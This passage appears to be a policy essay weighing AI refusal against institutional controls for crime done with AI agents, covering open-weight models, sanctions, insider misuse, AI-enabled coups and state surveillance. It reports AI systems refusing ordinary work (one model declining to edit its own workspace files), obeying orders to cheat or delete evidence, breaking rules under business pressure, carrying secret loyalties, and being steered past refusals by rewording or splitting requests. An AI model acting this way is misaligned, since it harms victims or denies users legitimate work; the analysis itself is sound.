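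Developers have more control before they release a model. They can filter dangerous material out of its training data, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a more robust protection for open-weight models. Filtering seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. It would therefore do little in Kendall's case, because a model that can write a firm payment reminder can also write a threat.

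A developer can also give defenders a head start. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify the model.

### How many months behind?

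Estimates of the gap between open and closed models depend on what researchers test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on an index of general ability and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses its own index. AISI and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, consider only hacking. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and separates those with public questions from those with secret ones.

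| Source | What it measured | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with secret questions | 8 to 10 months |

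The longer lag on secret questions suggests that public tests overstate open models' abilities, perhaps because developers have trained them on similar questions. Raschka notes that closed models may also have reached the same scores before their release. Three months is therefore probably the low end of the range. But the gap in hacking ability has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for most of 2025.

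A lag of a few months between closed and open models can be valuable if defenders use the time to fix weaknesses. The organisations that got access to Mythos Preview in April used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, Fasano and colleagues reported that a freely available model had similarly strong abilities. No comparable fix protects a teenager from a threatening email, so the lag in general ability did not protect Kendall once open models could write one.

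### What hardware does an agent need?

The best open-weight models don't fit on an ordinary computer. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would take up 160 gigabytes, the memory of five high-end gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each, and it would need more memory to run. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026), an investor who writes about AI. Compressed the same way, it would fill 44 of those cards.

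Smaller models catch up quickly, though. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best AI from a year or less earlier. If that still holds, someone with a good gaming computer can now run models roughly as capable as those the leading companies were selling in late 2025.

Open-weight models are capable enough for a lot of crime. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Uren thinks the same hacker could now get equally far with Qwen 3.6, which people can run locally. Anthropic reports that the software that turns a model into a hacking agent is also free to download, so a criminal doesn't have to write it.

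### How much crime uses downloaded models?

Nobody knows what share of AI-enabled crime involves open-weight models. The clearest evidence is on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which Bengio and colleagues report is most commonly made with modified open-weight image generators. The fake images of Kendall are such material, so his extortionists might well have used an open model to make them, even if they rented another model to write the emails.

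Most published cases of AI-assisted hacking and fraud involve rented models. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against about 30 targets, and a lone operator who used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. They argue that even sophisticated criminals prefer rented models because these are convenient and more capable.

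They may be right, but the cases are a biased sample. AI companies discover crimes by searching their own records, which don't cover self-hosted agents. Suppose criminals commit 1,000 crimes with AI agents, and companies detect 30 percent of those that use their models. If 900 of the crimes used rented models, the companies would report 270 cases. If 100 did, they would report 30. Either way, every reported case would involve a rented model.

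Police could produce a better estimate by recording which models they find on suspects' computers. The estimate would still miss criminals they never catch, but it wouldn't depend on an AI company noticing the crime.

The share may also rise as companies get stricter. The hacker in Addis Ababa had little reason to switch to an open model. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request and got the work done. If closed models had refused consistently, downloading a weaker open model would have been worth the trouble.

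### A computer at home

Suppose Kendall's extortionists live in his country and run their agent on a computer at home. No company sees what the agent is doing, so the police have to start from something it used, such as the chat server, the email account or the wallet that received the coins.

Once the police have a suspect, a home computer may give them better evidence than a rented account. Officers with a warrant can seize the machine, which may still hold the model, the gang's instructions and the fake images. A careful gang would encrypt or erase all this, but many criminals are not careful. The hacker in Addis Ababa edited a CV on the hijacked server used to launch the attacks, and this gave investigators a full name and a LinkedIn profile.

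Governments could try to monitor home computers before any crime takes place, but nearly all of the burden would fall on harmless people, as it would with licences for users. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the idea of computer chips that support only certified agents. These might intrude less, but they would take years to replace the graphics cards people already own.

The main protection against this kind of offender is that the owner lives within reach of the police and can expect punishment, an idea Shah proposed in 2020. This protection depends on the police having time to investigate.

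### A rented server

A gang without suitable hardware can pay a company to run an open-weight model for it. The gang then has an account with that company, which can keep records and ban customers much as OpenAI can. Chocron and colleagues therefore include such companies, for example OpenRouter and Fireworks AI, in their tracing method.

These companies may not watch very closely. In a controlled test, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 to attack six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 per version. No provider's safeguards stopped them, including Z.ai's. They had truthfully described the work as a security exercise, so the providers didn't necessarily make a mistake, but a criminal could have made the same claim. The model failed to break into Google Chrome, even after the team had spent about $100,000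 trying.

Alternatively, the gang could rent a bare server and install the model on it. The host would see the customer's account, bill and internet traffic, but not the instructions to the agent. It could still disconnect the server after a complaint and preserve its contents for the police. If computing providers had to check identities, the host would also have the customer's name, but the scheme Egan and Heim propose covers only very large customers.

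The gang's bill would be too small to stand out. If eight suitable chips cost $3 an hour each, the gang could run an agent for all 24 hours of Kendall's ordeal for $576. Paying by usage could be cheaper. AISI estimated that a long attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the Claude models it tested.

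American rules for computing providers would reach most of the world's AI hardware. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Rules with that reach would hamper a criminal business that ran thousands of large agents at once. But an extortionist who needs eight chips for a day could easily find them in the other 28 percent.

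### A host that won't cooperate

Some hosts attract criminals by ignoring complaints, and they often operate from countries whose governments leave them alone. A court order from Kendall's country has no force there, so other governments try to cut these hosts off from their suppliers and customers.

Governments can sanction offshore companies that host illegal activity. In July 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian company that it accused of renting servers to ransomware gangs and to sellers of password-stealing software. Americans may not do business with a sanctioned company, and foreign banks and network operators often stop dealing with it too. In November the Treasury sanctioned a British-registered company, Hypercore, which it said Aeza was using to move its internet addresses and evade the earlier sanctions. So the first sanctions disrupted Aeza enough to make it move,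 but didn't put it out of business. How much crime the sanctions prevented is unknown.

Sanctions, like the threat of losing a licence, should work better on a company with honest customers to lose, such as an AI provider that sells to businesses in Europe and America.

Police from several countries can also seize servers within their reach. Operation Endgame, a joint campaign that began in 2024, has disrupted many services that spread malicious software or help criminals use it. Uren reports that one action in June 2026 took down 106 servers and domains. Several services that the campaign disrupted earlier came back. SystemBC returned within three months and DanaBot within six, while Bumblebee, disrupted in May 2024, was back by that October.

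Even these recoveries took longer than those of the denial-of-service sellers, who typically reopened within a day or two. Endgame hit Bumblebee again in May 2025. Going by these dates, Bumblebee was out of action for up to five of the 12 months between the two operations. Uren cites research by the security company Proofpoint suggesting that such actions also make criminals distrust one another and sell to fewer strangers. But customers of the disrupted services often moved to others, and one password-stealing program, Rhadamanthys, gained users from the takedowns before the police acted against it too.

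These results apply more to businesses that rent out criminal agents than to gangs that run their own. Police can stop a rented agent by seizing the seller's servers, but a downloaded model keeps working because it doesn't need to contact an outside server.

### Can governments keep dangerous models out of circulation?

Most people download models from a few well-known websites, so a government could require those sites to remove models built for crime. In February 2025 the British government proposed making it an offence to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse images. Such a law can apply to an image generator adapted for abuse, but is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model that writes emails.

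A model removed from one site also tends to reappear on another. Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, banned models for generating images of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. 404 Media reported that by July users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The ban probably still deterred some casual users, who might not know where else to look.

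A ban on releasing powerful open-weight models would have to be international to work. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable open-weight models. According to Raschka, the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was about six months behind the best closed models in December 2026, while the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind. If the United States had banned only American releases, criminals could have used the better Chinese model.

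Washington considered a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models reportedly didn't cover open ones either when The Next Web published *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

China could do more, since its companies release the strongest open models. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse. But the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls might delay a future model, but they wouldn't affect GLM-5.3 or anything else people can already download.

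Even an effective worldwide ban on new releases would leave criminals with open models about as capable as today's. The ban would matter for crimes that need more capable models, but not for the extortion of Kendall.

### Controls that don't depend on the model

Some controls work regardless of which model a criminal uses or where it runs. An exchange within reach of the law can delay Kendall's transfer whether the gang's agent runs in Virginia or in a country that ignores American courts.

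Suppliers of physical goods have a similar advantage, because an agent can plan a poisoning but somebody has to obtain the poison. A chemical company can ask new customers what they want a chemical for, and a company that makes synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. One careless supplier can defeat these checks, as with the firms that set up shell companies. The checks also don't prevent extortion, fraud or data theft, which don't require such supplies.

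Governments can also repair the systems that criminals exploit. During the June 2026 operation, Dutch police removed malicious software from 14,971 websites that criminals had hijacked to infect visitors' computers. That month, a Canadian court allowed the country's intelligence service to clean infected home routers and other devices. Neither operation required anyone to identify or arrest the criminals. But these repairs alter equipment belonging to people who have done nothing wrong, so it matters that the Canadian service needed a court's approval.

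### Why not give up open weights?

Open-weight models also help the people trying to stop crime. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, The Next Web reports. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that defences which stop one attack can then protect against millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue could be right about technology companies and the critic about hospitals, since a technology company can install a new defence much faster.

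Researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety work, including AISI's own. An organisation that hosts its own model can keep confidential records away from AI companies, which matters to a clinic or a law firm. Open models can also be cheaper. GLM-5.2 cost about half as much to run as comparable American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

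Independence is perhaps the strongest argument for open models. Mozilla gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It builds them under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. A government can't switch off a model when users hold their own copies. When Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June, businesses that ran an open model on their own machines could keep working.

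Some supporters of open models have become more worried. After a wave of serious software vulnerabilities in October 2026, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise. Lambert also thought the strain on emergency response teams looked like a sign that the system was working, because more people were now fixing the flaws.

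### Does this count against refusal or against institutions?

Open weights support Shah's argument that a principal can replace an agent that refuses, because a gang can now run a replacement on its own computers without anyone's permission. But several of the institutional alternatives, namely licences for AI companies, identity checks, provider logs and account bans, fail in that situation just as refusal does. Shah's original proposal, to catch and punish the principal, is weakened less, although investigators have to work without the provider's records.

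Suppose that refusal and provider monitoring stop 40 percent of extortion attempts that use rented models, and that exchanges block the payment in 20 percent of the rest. Out of 100 attempts with rented models, 48 succeed. Out of 100 with self-hosted models, 80 succeed, because only the exchanges can intervene. If the self-hosted share of all attempts rose from 10 to 50 percent, the overall success rate would rise from about 51 to 64 percent, even though each control worked as well as before. Better payment controls would help with both kinds of attempt, so they become more valuable as more criminals host their own agents.

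Refusal keeps one advantage when the owner is honest. Suppose a small business downloads a model and uses it to collect overdue bills. No AI company is monitoring the agent, and if it threatens customers, the owner may not find out until one complains. But the owner has no reason to retrain the model to break the law, so any reluctance the developer trained into it remains.

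## Who checks a licensed company, a verified user or a state?

Licences and identity checks screen principals by who they are, so they don't stop an approved principal from ordering a crime. A gang might have to hide its identity to rent an AI agent, but a bank, a police officer or a government ministry could rent one in its own name, pass every check honestly and then tell the agent to break the law. They might still be caught through records, inspections or lawsuits, but only if somebody is willing to act on the evidence. That becomes less likely as the principal gains power over its overseers.

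### A bank with every licence it needed

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, had a federal charter and was under constant government supervision. In a $3 billion settlement with federal authorities in February 2020, it admitted that from 2002 to 2016 it had pressed employees to meet unrealistic sales targets. Thousands responded by opening accounts without customers' consent or selling products under false pretences. Some forged signatures or moved customers' money into accounts the customers didn't know about. A review that the bank commissioned found up to 3.5 million possibly unauthorised accounts.

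According to the Justice Department, one of the bank's internal investigators called the problem a "growing plague" in 2004, and another said the next year that it was "spiraling out of control". The bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, found in a 2017 review of its own work that its examiners had known of 700 whistleblower complaints by January 2010, but it found no record that they had investigated the cause. The bank's senior managers blamed individual employees and fired about 5,300 of them over five years, while keeping the sales targets.

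The Los Angeles Times reported on the pressure in 2013, and the city sued in 2015. In 2016 the city and two federal regulators fined the bank $185 million, about three days' profit. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing, and it kept that restriction until 2025. Regulators could hurt a licensed company, but they took more than a decade to do it.

Some employees refused to take part, but the scheme continued because others kept opening accounts. In 2017 the Labor Department ordered the bank to reinstate a manager who had lost his job after reporting suspected fraud, and to pay him about $5.4 million. If copies of a single law-following agent had done all the selling, every copy might have refused, and none would have risked losing a job by doing so.

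But the bank's leaders set targets that employees could hardly meet honestly, so they didn't need to order anyone to forge a signature. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to obey the law even when a principal's goals give them an incentive to break it. That is harder than refusing an openly illegal order, because the agent has to notice that its own plan is illegal. In the 2025 test based on EU law, described earlier, models often broke the law while carrying out harmless-looking requests.

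American law already tries to build lawfulness into companies. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that states grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes, and that directors who intentionally make a company break the law violate their duties to it. They see this as a precedent for AI agents designed to follow the law. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because Wells Fargo was subject to such rules throughout the scandal. Still, one can't tell from a single scandal how often the rules fail, since few people hear about the frauds they prevent.

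### Verified users who misuse their access

In December 2025 two American cybersecurity professionals pleaded guilty to conspiring to extort companies with ransomware. One had managed responses to cyberattacks, and the other had negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims. One company paid them and an accomplice about $1.2 million. Their jobs would have made them strong candidates for a programme that gives verified defenders access to a model that can write attack code.

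Nobody has published a rate of crime among verified users of AI agents, but other industries have measured insider misuse. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* attributed about 850 of some 10,600 confirmed breaches, or 8 percent, to people misusing access they had been given for work. This is a share of known breaches, so it doesn't measure what proportion of approved users commit crimes. Insider misuse may also be harder to detect, because it looks like ordinary work.

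Police officers have usually passed background checks, and their searches of official databases often leave a record. Even so, the Associated Press found in 2016 that American police officers and staff had resigned or been fired or suspended more than 325 times in three years for misusing confidential databases. Some had looked up romantic partners, neighbours or journalists. The count was incomplete because many departments didn't keep track of such cases.

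Reviewing audit logs can quickly reveal misuse by people with authorized access. In 2013 the inspector general of the US National Security Agency told a senator about 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused its surveillance systems. On his first day with access, one man searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend, and an audit found the searches four days later. Another man listened to foreign women's phone calls over about five years and was caught only after a woman he was seeing began to suspect him.

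Better procedures can also reduce misuse. The FBI can search communications that the government collected from foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including some of their exchanges with Americans. An internal audit found that 82 percent of the FBI's searches followed its rules before a set of reforms in 2021 and 2022, and 96 percent did afterwards. The reforms made staff deliberately choose to search this data, write down a reason for searching for an American, and get a lawyer's approval for large batches. Many of the earlier violations were misunderstandings, not crimes, but the failure rate fell by more than three-quarters without software that could judge the legality of each search. At 200,000 searches a year, a 4 percent failure rate would still mean 8,000 violations.

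An AI agent could refuse to search for an officer's former girlfriend only if it knew about the relationship, and it couldn't tell from her name alone that she wasn't a suspect. It could ask for a case number and check it, but its refusal would then depend on records that the police department keeps.

### When the president gives the order

O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about governments. In their second vignette, set in 2032, President Palmer is losing an election and secretly orders a team of military AI agents called Cyber SEAL Team Six to kill her opponent, Senator Stephens. The agents study his travel plans, take control of his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge, killing everyone on board. They route their messages through anonymous relays and imitate the coding style of foreign hackers so that investigators will blame another country.

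An identity check would have confirmed that Palmer was the president, and her agents were already authorised to carry out cyber operations. The government would hold the logs, and the federal prosecutors who might want them would work for Palmer. So would a licensing authority within the executive branch.

Palmer might be immune from prosecution even if someone proved that she gave the order. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that former presidents have broad immunity for official acts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that this could protect a president who ordered the Navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a rival. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that the human commandos would still have a legal duty to refuse. They could go to prison if they obeyed. An AI agent doesn't fear prison, so replacing the commandos with obedient agents would remove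 a check that applies even when the president is immune.

Suppose an illegal order needs ten officials to carry it out, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten comply is about 11 percent. If AI agents that always obey replace eight of them, the chance rises to 64 percent. These figures exaggerate the protection that humans provide if officials tend to follow one another, or if a president can easily replace those who refuse.

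That happened in October 1973, when President Nixon ordered the dismissal of Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office. The next official in line dismissed Cox the same evening, and a federal judge ruled the following month that the dismissal was illegal. The refusals delayed Nixon by only a few hours, but they caused a public outcry that forced him to accept a new special prosecutor and helped start the impeachment process. An AI agent's refusal could have a similar effect only if Congress and the press heard about it.

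Ordinary officials can also abuse state power. In the earlier prison example, an AI warden illegally stops the medicine that would save a prisoner's sight, and the prisoner has nobody to sue afterwards. He tries to get an emergency court order, but his lawyer can't return his call until the next day. A court might have stopped the warden if the prisoner had reached one in time.

Some abuses would be much harder to notice. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan imagine tax agents that choose political opponents for audits without leaving any record of the decision. The people audited would have little evidence to take to court. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think law enforcement and lawsuits can probably provide "a significant guardrail" against private users of henchmen, but they don't think these are enough when the government is the user.

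### Could AI make a coup easier?

A would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove this need by doing their work. They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone involved in building the systems could give them a loyalty that stays secret until the coup. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use its skill at planning, persuasion and hacking to overpower everyone else.

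Refusal addresses the open kind of loyalty most directly. If the military's agents refuse orders to seize power illegally, a president can't use them for a coup without first replacing or retraining them. Secret loyalties are harder to address, because an agent could refuse every illegal order in a test and still obey one person who knows a hidden password. Davidson and colleagues therefore want independent experts to inspect powerful systems for secret loyalties and several institutions to share access to the best AI. They keep refusal alongside these outside controls partly because the people in charge of the controls may be the ones planning the coup.

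Nobody has yet used AI to replace an army in this way, so these arguments are about a future risk. But governments have already begun using AI to replace some of the people who do their surveillance.

### Governments that used Claude for surveillance

Anthropic found that states and their contractors had used Claude to build surveillance tools and watch dissidents between January and July 2026. In China, a religious affairs intelligence unit had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. It wrote files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and members of the Falun Gong spiritual movement, noting scandals and other information that officials could use to pressure them. With far fewer analysts, the unit had fewer people who might have refused this work.

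Claude refused some requests, but its refusals were often partial.

| Operation | What Claude refused | What it did anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese monitoring of domestic dissent | A first request for a weekly report | Named ten private citizens as targets for "control" after the user asked again |
| Chinese recruitment of informants on Uyghurs in Syria | Covert interrogation and fake personas on a large scale | Drafted messages to possible informants and translated their replies |
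| Surveillance by two Iranian units | Explicit requests for profiling and propaganda | Built tools, including a browser extension that secretly collected people's identities |

Another Iranian user built software for spying on people inside the country. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but refused less consistently when the user split the work into small tasks that looked like ordinary web development. A gang could exploit the same weakness, but a state has more staff to divide the work among.

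The Malian case is the clearest example of a state project designed to evade the state's own law. A consultant, probably working with Mali's intelligence service, used Claude to build a platform that could monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. Malian law requires a court order before certain surveillance records can be disclosed. The consultant removed the warrant requirement from the part of the platform that writes an intelligence file on any phone number. A law-following agent would have had good reason to refuse this change because it let officials bypass a court. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the platform kept working because it ran on local models.

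Anthropic could investigate these users because they sent their requests through its service. It has much less information about what the American military does with Claude.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The American defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, uses Claude Gov, a special version of Anthropic's model. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing these terms and can't directly see how the department uses the model. A monitoring tool gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the tool can't block anything.

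An AI supplier may know little about how a military uses its model, even when something goes wrong. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Amodei said that a human makes the final decision. These statements don't establish that Claude was involved or that anyone committed a crime.

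In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing surveillance law hadn't anticipated what AI could do.

At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department had other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that the company could not "in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage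 or spy on the government. He also barred defence contractors from doing business with Anthropic. The company responded that no "intimidation or punishment" would change its position.

Two courts then reached different conclusions. On 27 August the district court in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. The judge found it undisputed that Anthropic had no back door into Claude once the department had deployed it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a different law. The judges held, by two votes to one, that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case,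 which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute was about contract terms, not a model's refusal to follow an illegal order. A law-following agent might have done some of what Anthropic wanted to prohibit, since the department was asking only for lawful uses. But the appeals court's reasoning could discourage suppliers from building in refusals. A department that fears hidden limits on what an agent will do may see one that refuses orders as unreliable. Suppliers could reduce that fear by disclosing exactly which laws the agent follows and letting the department test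 it before buying.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a company shouldn't keep "a private veto over lawful operations" after becoming part of a military system. It wants officials who answer to the public to decide how the country fights. This objection is stronger against limits chosen by a company than against a duty to obey laws that Congress passed. Anthropic also says operational decisions belong to the military, and that its two exceptions concern broad areas of use.

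### Courts, legislatures and inspectors

Different parts of a government can check one another. A court can overrule a president, a legislature can cut off funding, and an inspector can expose a crime that an agency has hidden. These are institutional controls too, and O'Keefe and colleagues recognise that the separation of powers is one of the main protections against lawless government. In the California ruling, a court protected a company from the president who had tried to punish it.

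That ruling came six months after the punishment began. Anthropic knew what the government had done and could afford to sue. Someone under secret surveillance might not know that their rights had been violated or whom to sue. No later ruling could bring back Senator Stephens. Courts and inspectors can therefore probably do more against a programme that lasts for years than against a single killing.

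Congress could act earlier through its control of spending. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that it fund government AI agents only if an agency can prove, using a specified test, that the agents follow the law. Their condition would apply to the most coercive work, such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment, and could exempt harmless jobs such as writing leaflets for national parks. The test would be more trustworthy if the evaluators didn't answer to the president, whose orders the agents might have to refuse.

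A president could try to avoid the rule by ordering a model without refusals, and Hegseth's remark about other suppliers suggests that finding one might be easy. The government could also retrain an open-weight model itself. Refusal would then work only if Congress or the courts could stop the president from switching, so it would depend on the same institutions it was meant to support. Refusal could still give them time to act. Switching one small team of agents might take an afternoon, but replacing thousands across an army would probably involve many people and attract attention, especially if the law required a new test for each model.

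Another option is to keep AI agents out of sensitive government jobs. O'Keefe and colleagues don't rule this out, but they doubt that governments will accept it for long. Agents could make public services cheaper and faster, other countries may adopt them first, and officials might need them to supervise AI in the private sector. Requiring agents to follow the law would let the government keep some of these benefits, but it could also slow adoption, which O'Keefe and colleagues consider perhaps the most significant objection to their proposal.

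### Who decides what the law says?

A president rarely describes an order as illegal. In 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, advised that waterboarding prisoners would not violate the law against torture. Interrogators relied on that advice, which the government later withdrew. An AI agent that accepted the office's opinions as law would have had no reason to refuse, and rejecting them would have meant overruling the officials responsible for interpreting the law.

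O'Keefe and colleagues leave this question open. If agents instead followed their best prediction of what a court would decide, a president's lawyers would have less influence over them. But some disputes about presidential power never reach a court. Judges would also gain a new power, because a single ruling could change the behaviour of every government agent at once. To reduce that risk, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of randomly chosen judges could hear such cases.

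In an autocracy, the law itself may require abuses. If a government banned a religion, a law-following agent working for it might identify believers, report them and refuse to help them hide. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that an agent that promotes the rule of law in a republic could promote "rule by law" in an autocracy. Much of the Chinese surveillance that Anthropic disrupted followed official priorities, so an agent trained to obey Chinese law might have been more willing to help than Claude was.

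Human officials sometimes disobey for reasons unrelated to the law. On the night the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, Harald Jäger, an officer at a border crossing, opened the gate to a growing crowd without orders. An AI guard built only to follow East German law would have kept the gate shut.

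## Which crimes does refusal catch that institutions miss, and the reverse?

Refusal works best against crimes that are obvious from the order, such as making a threat, and it can stop them before anyone gets hurt. AI companies, banks and the police do better against crimes made up of tasks that each look innocent. But agents still obey some plainly criminal orders, and institutions often notice a pattern only after people have lost money.

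### How often do agents obey?

Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that a principal's authority never overrides the law. They expect that the training developers already give their models will make an AI agent refuse a malicious user in many cases.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and language models respond to the same instructions. The researchers paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six, so participants could earn more by lying. In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for someone else to do the reporting, and the researchers gave these to both other participants and language models. Some of the instructions asked for a six every time. In a second version, which was closer to a real crime, participants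 earned money by sorting numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35 percent of it to the Red Cross as a tax.

People carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the orders to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 95 percent of such orders in the die game and 60 percent in the tax game.

Köbis and colleagues then tried three warnings: a general reminder about honesty, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a flat prohibition. They put each one either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the principal's message. GPT-4, the oldest model, mostly stopped cheating whichever warning it got. The other three models mostly kept cheating unless the flat prohibition came at the end of the message. Such a warning is hard to use against criminals, because somebody has to foresee the crime and add the right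 prohibition to the criminal's order.

People also sought more cheating when they didn't have to ask for it explicitly. About 95 percent were honest when they reported die rolls themselves, but only about 15 percent chose full accuracy when they could set a machine's goal on a dial running from accuracy to profit. Principals who could pick an agent by its past reports preferred dishonest ones, which supports Shah's argument that a passenger will replace a chauffeur who won't speed.

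All four models date from before 2025, and lying for a few cents is much less serious than extortion. Models can respond quite differently to a serious crime. *I must delete the evidence* simulates a case in which an employee who has found evidence of fraud writes that he is bleeding in the basement, and the chief executive orders the agent to delete the employee's messages. Across 16 models, agents obeyed in 105 of 160 runs. Seven models always obeyed and four never did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had carried out 98 percent of the orders to cheat at dice, refused all ten times. GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee every time.

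But GPT-5.2 rarely objected to the Addis Ababa hacker's work. A model that reliably refuses explicit orders to break the law may still help a criminal who never gives such an order.

Ordinary business pressure can also lead agents to break rules. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested 12 models as purchasing assistants inside a company. Financial incentives, managers' demands, pressure from employees and news of how others had fared each caused large compliance failures. Putting the rule in the agent's instructions was not enough to prevent them. Stating the penalty could even backfire, because models then weighed it against the gains from breaking the law, and found the gains larger, instead of treating the law as a duty. These were ordinary models, yet they reasoned the way O'Keefe and colleagues expect an AI henchman to reason.

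Models from 2026 refuse most openly malicious tasks. In Anthropic's tests without extra safeguards, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 88 percent of malicious tasks that involved operating a computer, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 refused 78 percent, according to HackerNoon, a technology site. Newer models aren't always better at refusing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious agent tasks about as often as other recent Claude models, but cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5, an earlier model. The safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website improved the results, but a criminal who connects their own software to the model can leave them out.

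### Refusing lawful work

Making an agent more suspicious can lead it to refuse more crimes, but may also make it refuse more honest people. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious programming requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more harmless ones.

An agent may wrongly refuse even to edit its own files. In *1GC-7RC* (2026), a test of how well agents do research tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook the files in its workspace for a stranger's code that needed checking for malware, so it refused to edit them and could make no progress. The researchers solved the problem by telling every agent that the files belonged to it and that it should ignore internal reminders suggesting otherwise. A criminal could tell an agent much the same thing about somebody else's files.

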